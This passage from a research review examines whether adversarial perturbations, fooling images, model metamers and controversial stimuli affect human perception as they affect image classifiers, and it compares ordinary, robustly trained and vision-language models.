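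When the correct answer was available, the perturbation also caused more errors than the flipped noise. Each person had one score for each pair of categories, and 61 of the 91 scores were lower with the perturbation, when about 45 would be expected by chance. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later report of the same data, puts the rise in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives a drop in accuracy of about 10%, presumably measured against untouched photographs.

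Elsayed and colleagues wrote that the images generally do not fool people who have no time limit. They based this on looking at the images and on an email survey in which 13 participants judged one image of a spider that people had often taken for a snake. When 50 people later sorted the dog and cat images online without a time limit, they made more errors with the perturbation than with the flipped noise (13.5% against 8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues concede that some of the effect may come from noise covering the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

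### Two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues, a Google team with several of the same members, then tried much smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. To detect a slight influence, they showed two altered versions of the same photograph, such as one of a vase of flowers, side by side and asked questions like "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both versions came from the same photograph, its subject couldn't explain a preference for either.

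They made the perturbations with six classifiers and limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. They also optimised the changes to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling, because online participants have different screens. The model of the retina made no reliable difference. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people completed 96 trials each, not counting attention checks. The instructions asked participants to use their own judgement but also mentioned that a machine would do the same task.

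| Experiment | The photograph shows | The two versions | Choices above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the target, such as a cat | one made more cat-like for classifiers, one less | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | something else | one pushed towards "cat", one with the same change mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | something else | one pushed towards "cat", one towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

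Each of the three designs has a weakness. In Experiment 2, the change that raises the "cat" score might simply sharpen the cat. Experiment 3 avoids this by giving both versions the same noise, but the unmirrored version looked more distorted, and people might have picked whichever picture seemed odder. A separate control showed that they didn't. In Experiment 4, people judged the same kind of pair under both questions, so a preference for sharper or noisier pictures couldn't make them choose one version for "cat" and the other for "truck". The drawback is that people had to answer a question that makes little sense, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

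Experiment 3 also suggests that at least part of the effect depends on how the noise fits the photograph under it, a point Veerabadran and colleagues don't discuss. Mirroring the noise destroys that fit, but it would preserve any overall tint or furry texture, as well as a small cat face hidden in the noise, like the objects visible in some of Zhou and Firestone's patches. If people had responded only to such things, they would have had no reason to prefer the unmirrored version.

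Perturbations made for classifiers do sway people, but only slightly. With changes of at most two levels, people in Experiment 4 chose the version that the attack predicted on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A classifier not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. On the d′ scale used above for fooling images, these figures are about 0.07 and 1.5, though the comparison is rough because a classifier has no trial-to-trial noise. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

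It is also unclear whether the perturbations sway everyone a little or a few people a lot. If each person saw the four sizes equally often, they had 24 trials at the smallest size, and chance alone would spread their scores by about 10 points. The reported effect sizes imply a similar spread, which makes a highly susceptible minority unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

People's preferences also tended to be stronger on pairs where the outside classifier's preference was stronger. The rank correlations were only 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. But each is based on 1,536 items with roughly 24 human answers apiece, and chance alone shifts a score based on 24 answers by more than the average effect, so even a close relationship would look weak.

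### Why a naming test can miss the effect

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) seems to contradict these findings. The researchers showed people a perturbed photograph for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick one of nine animal categories. Perturbations computed on robustly trained classifiers changed people's answers and pushed them toward the target category, while those computed on an ordinary classifier had little effect on the answers and none toward the target.

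The sizes of the changes don't explain the difference. Gaziv and colleagues measured the total change over all pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, and tested changes up to and above 30. Changing every colour value by 16 levels in an image of the size they used comes to at most 24 on that measure.

They used one classifier at a time, whereas the Google team combined several. The question they asked also matters. If a perturbation makes a dog look more like a cat by 0.2 standard deviations of a person's trial-to-trial noise, its effect on the answers depends on how strongly the picture already looks like a dog. The leads of 4 and 1.5 in this table are invented for illustration.

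| Test | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|
| name a picture seen clearly (dog leads cat by 4) | 0.2% say "cat" | 0.4% say "cat" |
| name a picture flashed briefly (dog leads by 1.5) | 14% say "cat" | 18% say "cat" |
| pick the more cat-like of two versions | 50% pick the perturbed one | 56% pick the perturbed one |

The same shift would be invisible when people name pictures, modest when pictures are flashed briefly, and easy to detect when people compare pairs. Veerabadran and colleagues' own data fit this, since people who named single perturbed pictures made few errors even at 16 levels. The results are therefore compatible, and they indicate that perturbations from ordinary classifiers seldom change what people say a photograph shows.

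More recent papers complicate that last point but do not settle it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, often make people choose the wrong label. These pictures are hard to recognize even unaltered, so a small change can have more effect. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes changes of at most 8 levels that fooled one specially defended classifier and "not infrequently" also altered what people saw, but this was an informal observation, not an experiment.

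*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) tested people on digits generated so that classifiers would be uncertain or disagree about them. The study collected 116,715 usable answers from 246 people and used them to build a set of digits that people read in different ways. Because these are synthetic digits rather than altered photographs, they can't confirm the Google results, but they suggest that classifiers can help find images people disagree about.

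Evidence from the brain is more limited. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a 2019 brain-imaging study in which early visual areas responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) still describes the effect of targeted noise on such brain responses as unknown.

### Shared statistics or two different phenomena

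Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and classifiers are both sensitive to "subtle, higher-order statistics of natural images". Higher-order statistics are regularities in how groups of pixels vary together, unlike simpler statistics such as average brightness or contrast. A classifier could learn that certain faint contour patterns accompany cats, and people might have learned the same regularity without knowing it.

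Their main argument rests on a comparison of two families of classifier. Convolutional classifiers, such as AlexNet, apply small filters across the picture, a design inspired by the visual system. Self-attention classifiers, which were not inspired by it, cut the picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. Perturbations from both families biased people's choices, to 51.5% for convolutional classifiers and 52.5% for self-attention classifiers, and the difference was not reliable. Since both families had an effect, a resemblance between the classifier's wiring and the brain's can't be the main cause. The likely common source is the photographs and what there is to learn from them.

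This is a reasonable inference, but nobody varied the statistics themselves to see whether the effect followed. Another of their experiments makes it harder to say what people respond to. When people chose between a version from each family, both pushed towards "cat" by up to 16 levels, they picked the self-attention version 60% to 63% of the time. If both tests measured cat-likeness and used perturbations of similar size, biases of 51.5% and 52.5% would predict only about 51%, so something else probably contributed. The self-attention perturbations follow the edges in a photograph more closely, and people tended to pick the version with stronger edges. Because both versions were pushed towards the same target, there was no reversed question to show whether people found the version they picked more cat-like or merely more like a drawing of something.

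The opposing view is that a slight lean in people and a confident error in a classifier are different phenomena. A classifier that labels the vase "cat" fails to recognize the vase, whereas a person still sees a vase and may lean faintly towards "cat", which shows up only over thousands of trials. The Google team calls the object in the photograph the predominant signal and the perturbation a subordinate one. People follow the predominant signal, while classifiers follow the subordinate one. The same issue arose with the patched photographs.

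Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that an effect can carry over from classifiers to people even when the two correspond only in part. Such an effect therefore doesn't show that people and classifiers draw the line between cats and dogs in the same place. This caution applies to the Google experiments too.

The two readings may describe different parts of the same perturbation. A classifier's error can depend both on quirks that no other system shares and on features that many systems have learned. An attack on several classifiers favours the shared features, which are the ones that might also affect people. Elsayed and colleagues illustrate this informally with one cat photograph, which looked less and less like a dog as they reduced the number of classifiers used in the attack. Gaziv and colleagues could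 not steer people with a single ordinary classifier, which also fits, although the naming test might have missed a small effect.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) gives some evidence that part of what a classifier responds to is not shared with people. Borji reversed the usual attack by making large, obvious changes that ruin a picture while one classifier still gives the correct label with almost complete confidence. A second classifier, which had not guided the changes, still gave the correct label for about 97% of handwritten digits, 36% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% of ImageNet photographs. So for full-sized photographs, whatever kept the first classifier confident usually did not keep the second one correct. The evidence that people can't recognise these pictures is weaker, because Borji tested only five people and otherwise used other classifiers as stand-ins.

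There is good evidence that people and classifiers share some sensitivity to these perturbations. Image degradation alone can't explain why people lean towards a particular wrong label, or why their preference depends on the question they are asked. The evidence that people and classifiers recognise objects in the same way is much weaker, because the shared sensitivity shifts people's choices by a few percentage points and doesn't change what object they see.

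### What this means for fooling images

These results support a cautious version of Zhou and Firestone's claim that people and classifiers use similar features. They also avoid two of the objections to the fooling-image tests. People in the pair experiments did not choose from a list of labels, so poor foils could not have made the task easy. And the experiments measure people's own perception, so it is not a problem if they project that perception onto a machine.

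In the pair experiments, a bias of 5 to 7 points corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 0.92 for the regular fooling images with random foils. A faint sensitivity to the classifier's features can therefore account for only a small part of people's agreement on fooling images. Most of it must come from easily visible features, such as red stitching or an orange curve, which is roughly what critics such as Dujmović and colleagues argue.

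Biases from a change of two levels also suggest that the eye's limits are less strict than Zhou and Firestone assumed when they used them to explain why people fail to respond to tiny changes. The famous panda is a harder case than any of these pictures, though, because its change was, according to Elsayed and colleagues, too slight for an ordinary image file to store.

People did not score detectably above chance (33.3%) on the critics' gradient-made static. A d′ of 0.2 would have raised their score to about 39%, a gap that 200 participants should have revealed. The effect may have been absent because the critics attacked a single classifier, or because their images began as random noise, with no edges or objects for the changes to fit. If the effect depends on how a perturbation lines up with a photograph, as the mirrored control suggests, it would not occur in static.

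The photograph experiments can't explain why AlexNet can be 99% confident in its label for an image with no recognizable object, because every photograph in them still contained an object that people continued to see.

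## Whether the answer depends on how the classifier was trained

Most of the classifiers in the fooling-image experiments date from 2012 to 2018, and their training rewarded only correct labels, not reliance on the features that people use. People's weak agreement with AlexNet may therefore hold for neural networks in general, or only for networks trained as AlexNet was.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice

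Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well although people can't make sense of them. By a feature they mean any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

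A useful feature therefore tends to be high for pictures with one label and low for pictures with the other. It is also robust if it still points the right way after an opponent has made the worst permitted small change δ to every picture:

average of [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a texture measure averages 0.5 in favour of the right label, and a permitted change can move it by 0.8. The worst-case average is then −0.3, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, so a classifier will learn both robust and non-robust ones.

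Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of perturbed images to show that non-robust features exist in real photographs. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, chose a target label such as "cat", and changed the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat". They then gave it the label "cat" in the new training set, although anyone could see a dog. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

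One version used random target labels, so the visible object was almost no help in predicting the label. The other version gave all images in a given category the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from the visible objects in this second version would label real dogs as cats, for example, and its accuracy would be close to zero.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, 10 labels | Restricted ImageNet, 9 labels |
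|---|---|---|
| original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Even the last row is far above the 10% or 11% expected from guessing. Only the slight perturbations connected the pictures to their assigned labels, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs and go with the correct label there.

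Ilyas and colleagues think transfer happens because classifiers trained on similar photographs pick up the same fragile patterns, which people don't notice. Zhou and Firestone instead explained it by core features that people notice too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with fixed wrong labels, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network. Five designs is a small sample, but their explanation fits Dujmović and colleagues' finding that people find labels no easier to predict for images that fool nine classifiers out of ten.

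Eric Wallace objected that the second classifier had merely learned from the first, which was trained on correct labels and then used to choose the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that only non-robust features could have been transferred. Their reply seems right for the fixed wrong labels, because what the second classifier learned from the first helped it label photographs that neither network had trained on, so it can't be specific to those two networks.

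Other work suggests limits to what the account explains. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Preetum Nakkiran made perturbed images from which a classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of trained parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are less useful than ordinary ones, because otherwise a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

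A feature is non-robust if a small change can reverse it, whether or not people can see the feature. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many non-robust features may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A classifier that relies too heavily on whiskers is easy to fool, even though whiskers are familiar to people.

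### Error, real pattern or artefact

Critics of neural networks treat non-robust features as noise, while defenders treat them as real patterns in the data. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Buckner thinks that some may be artefacts, systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world.

The Doppler effect is his simplest example. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. A naive listener draws the wrong conclusion, while a weather forecaster who understands the effect uses it to measure speed. Another example is rebuilding a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves only squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives a false value for the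 signal there. It might help someone timing heartbeats, but it could lead someone setting a pacemaker's voltage to make a serious mistake.

A pattern that people can't see can still be real. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, so plumage that looks bland to us may stand out to them. Buckner argues that people's failure to see a pattern doesn't show whether it is real.

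He proposes to find out by triangulation, which means applying many different learning methods to the same data. A feature that keeps turning up is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. In the last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, ten classifiers agreed about an image, but this is a weak version of the test because all ten learned from ImageNet.

Networks trained by different methods can all learn the same misleading pattern if they share training photographs. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a classifier that separates pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Any network trained on those photographs could learn this pattern, which predicts the labels but has nothing to do with the animals.

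Whether a pattern is real matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to use a network's predictions, for example about how proteins fold, but it matters less for the dispute about fooling images. If AlexNet labels static "robin" because of a pattern that occurs in photographs of robins, the label is more reasonable than it seemed, but AlexNet is still a poor model of people who don't use that pattern.

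### Classifiers that can't rely on fragile patterns

If non-robust features are what separates classifiers from people, a classifier that can't use them should produce images that people can read. Robust training makes such a classifier. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average error on the training pictures small. Robust training makes this quantity small instead:

average over pictures of [ max over permitted δ of error(x + δ, y) ]

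At each training step, the computer finds the small change to an image that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to give the original label anyway. Relying on a feature that such a change can reverse therefore leads to errors during training.

In the naming test by Gaziv and colleagues, only perturbations from robustly trained versions of ResNet-50 steered people towards a chosen animal. The largest standard perturbation size, 30, corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On the same measure as the 30, two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

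At size 30, perturbations from the best robustly trained version made people abandon the original category on about 90% of trials. When the perturbation aimed at a chosen animal, people picked that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal up to the same size had no effect. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original category. Disrupting people still took a change about twice as large as disrupting a second robustly trained network.

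Gaziv and colleagues also started from other pictures, including pure noise.

| Starting picture | People who chose the target animal |
|---|---|
| photograph from the same collection | 60% |
| photograph of the same kinds of animal from elsewhere | 51% |
| arbitrary photograph from the internet | 55% |
| random noise | 70% |

The last row is the closest match to the static that Dujmović and colleagues made with gradients, which people labelled no better than chance. On the d′ scale, 70% with nine options is about 2, more than twice the figure for the regular fooling images. In Dujmović's three-option test, a d′ of 2 would have given about 87% agreement, but agreement was 33%. These are rough calculations made for this report. The static in that test also had smaller changes, and some of the robust network's targets looked unconvincing when it started from noise. Still, the gap is too large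 for the chance result to hold for every classifier that a gradient method might attack.

Golan and colleagues point out that when a perturbation is large, a person and a classifier may give the altered picture the same label because it fits what the picture now shows, so neither has been fooled. If a robustly trained network turns a picture of a dog into something most people call a bird, "bird" is a fair label. Such agreement is better evidence that the network's "bird" category overlaps with ours, as Zhou and Firestone wanted to show for AlexNet, and it doesn't establish that robustly trained classifiers make the same mistakes as people.

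### Matching a network's whole internal response

The label is only the last thing a classifier computes. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked at the stages before it. They took a photograph, recorded the network's activity at some stage, and then changed an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activity there. If A is the activity for the photograph and A′ the activity for the synthetic image, the procedure makes

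‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

as small as possible over 24,000 steps. The result is a model metamer. Because each stage works only on the output of the one before, a match at one stage carries through to the end, and the classifier gives both pictures the same label. A fooling image only has to win the final contest between labels. A metamer from a late stage is close to indistinguishable from the photograph as far as the rest of the network is concerned.

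People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, so chance was 6.25%. Metamers from early stages looked much like the photograph. For all ten ordinary networks, recognition fell stage by stage to close to chance at the last stages. People's wrong answers for the late stages also had no reliable pattern, whereas people tend to agree about the regular fooling images.

The result was the same for the five of the ten networks that had trained on much larger collections of pictures. Networks trained without labels did no better, nor did networks trained to rely less on texture. Feather and colleagues also compared how well 26 vision networks handled unusual pictures such as silhouettes, an ability that more training data is known to improve. This ability had no reliable relation to how recognisable a network's metamers were.

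Feather and colleagues found that robust training made metamers more recognisable in every variant they tried, but training with random noise of the same size didn't. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the researchers note that having only 16 options inflates the scores. Among 25 robustly trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have reliably more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.31, P = 0.099).

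Robust training directly reduces a classifier's reactions to things people ignore, which perturbed photographs reveal. It does not work directly on the opposite problem, revealed by metamers, in which the classifier ignores things people react to. Fooling images seem to measure something of both, because AlexNet reacts to red stitching and also ignores the absence of a ball. The two problems can vary separately, as two modified versions of AlexNet illustrate. Both resisted fooling images and small perturbations about equally well, and better than the original, but the version that filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images had much more recognisable metamers than the version with a front end modelled on the visual cortex.

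In the test most relevant to the fooling-image dispute, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to other networks. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, and across all the networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were the ones that people recognised. The *eLife* reviewers had asked Dujmović and colleagues whether a second classifier would do better than people on gradient-made static. For metamers, it often wouldn't. A person's failure on such an image may reflect the quirks of one network more than the difference between networks and brains.

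Each person may also have private quirks of this kind, in which case the networks would be no stranger than we are. Nobody can check, because making a metamer requires access to every unit in the system. Feather and colleagues reply that robust training and filtering out fine detail removed much of the quirkiness from their networks, so a system that recognises objects doesn't need it.

### Letting people decide between two classifiers

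Fooling images set one classifier against people. Golan and colleagues set two classifiers against each other and used people as judges. They looked for images that classifier A labels 7 and classifier B labels 3, by starting from noise and raising this score:

c(x) = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability classifier A gives that image x contains a 7, and the other terms are defined the same way. If A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.05 to 7, the score is 0.8. Since the score is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only when both classifiers are confident and disagree. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75. A person can't agree with both classifiers on these images, so each answer is evidence against at least one of them.

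Golan and colleagues also dropped the forced choice. Thirty people rated how probable each of the ten digits was in each image, and they could give every digit zero. The classifiers could do the same, because they had a separate yes-or-no output for each digit instead of softmax. These changes remove two of the complaints about the earlier tests.

The study tested nine classifiers of handwritten digits. When both classifiers in a pair had learned only to map images to labels, the images mostly looked meaningless to people, and neither classifier's answer matched theirs. One of these networks had been trained on many non-digit images but still classified meaningless images as digits, much as LeNet did after Nguyen and colleagues gave it an extra label for fooling images.

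Analysis by Synthesis, a different kind of network, best predicted people's ratings. It learns a separate model of how each digit looks and labels an image according to which model accounts for it best. When Golan and colleagues paired it with an ordinary classifier, the image almost always turned into a digit that people could read, and it was the digit this network had chosen. This is good evidence for what Nguyen and colleagues suspected in 2014, that a model of how probable a picture is would resist fooling images.

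The evidence comes from small pictures, however. Analysis by Synthesis reportedly fails to scale up even to CIFAR-10, so for those photographs Golan and colleagues used a hybrid that learns both to label pictures and to estimate how probable they are. The hybrid predicted the ratings of 60 people best overall, followed by robustly trained classifiers. On the controversial images alone, the two were about equal.

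The ranking of the classifiers changed on ordinary test pictures. Plain classifiers predicted people's answers to normal digits better than Analysis by Synthesis did, and a network first trained on ImageNet was best for normal CIFAR-10 photographs. Which classifier seems most human therefore depends on the images, as it did when Dujmović and colleagues swapped one "penguin" image for another. No network in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

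### Larger models and models that use language

Since 2018, developers have trained vision models on far more pictures, often collected from the web with their captions. The models have become much more accurate, but it is less clear that their mistakes have become more like the ones people make.

*LAION-C* (2025) compares people with various vision models on distorted pictures designed to be hard even for models trained on web-scale datasets. Error consistency between models and people, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The paper calls the remaining differences "still quite large" and the range similar to that in earlier work.

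A low score on this measure has become harder to interpret as models improve. Suppose a model labels every picture correctly and a person labels a share p correctly. Both will be right on a share p of the pictures, which is exactly the overlap expected by chance, so error consistency is 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that, in general, a model's score must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. The study also finds that low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail, brings models' behaviour closer to people's. That agrees with what Feather and colleagues saw when they filtered AlexNet's internal images.

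More training data does help models with some tasks that people find easy. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), models had to recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. Their accuracy correlated much more strongly with the size of the training set (r = 0.81) than with the amount of computation per picture (r = 0.33). But the study did not measure whether models erred on the same pictures as people.

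Vision-language models, which take a picture and answer in words, show a similar mixture. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) finds that recent models make fewer errors of every type than older systems when they describe scenes, but still noticeably rely on different parts of the picture than people do. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) tested how models read charts and found that every model's pattern of errors matched people's far less closely than people's patterns match one another. The closest match was GPT-4V, which newer models have long since replaced, and charts are very different from photographs of objects.

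Fooling images also work on newer designs such as CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits any piece of text and that many later systems build on. Freiberger (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, made single images that score highly for many different captions at once, although people find them unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions. Images made for a few captions also scored highly for many others with related meanings. A person could hardly predict a single label for such a picture, since dozens of captions score highly.

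Models that answer in sentences can say that a picture shows nothing in particular, which AlexNet could not. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gives two examples. Asked about a photograph of a sheep under increasing noise, GPT-4V first identified the tag on the sheep's ear, then reported a blue blanket with 90% confidence, and finally described only coloured noise, with 30% confidence. Claude recognised a bridge in Kyoto, but as the blur increased it placed the scene at Lake Como with 75% confidence instead of declining to answer. These are single cases with degraded photographs and models that are no longer current, but they suggest that models don't always decline to identify a picture when they can.

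There appears to be no published test in which a vision-language model from 2025 or 2026 labels the 48 images Zhou and Firestone used. Such a test would be cheap to run and would let a model answer that the golden blob looks like a bagel but isn't one, which Zhou and Firestone thought AlexNet might have said if it could. But a good score would be hard to interpret. The images have been online with their labels for more than a decade, so a model may have been trained on them, and Nguyen and colleagues evolved them to fool AlexNet, not its successors. A fair test would need new images, evolved to fool the model being tested, and a new group of people to guess its answers.
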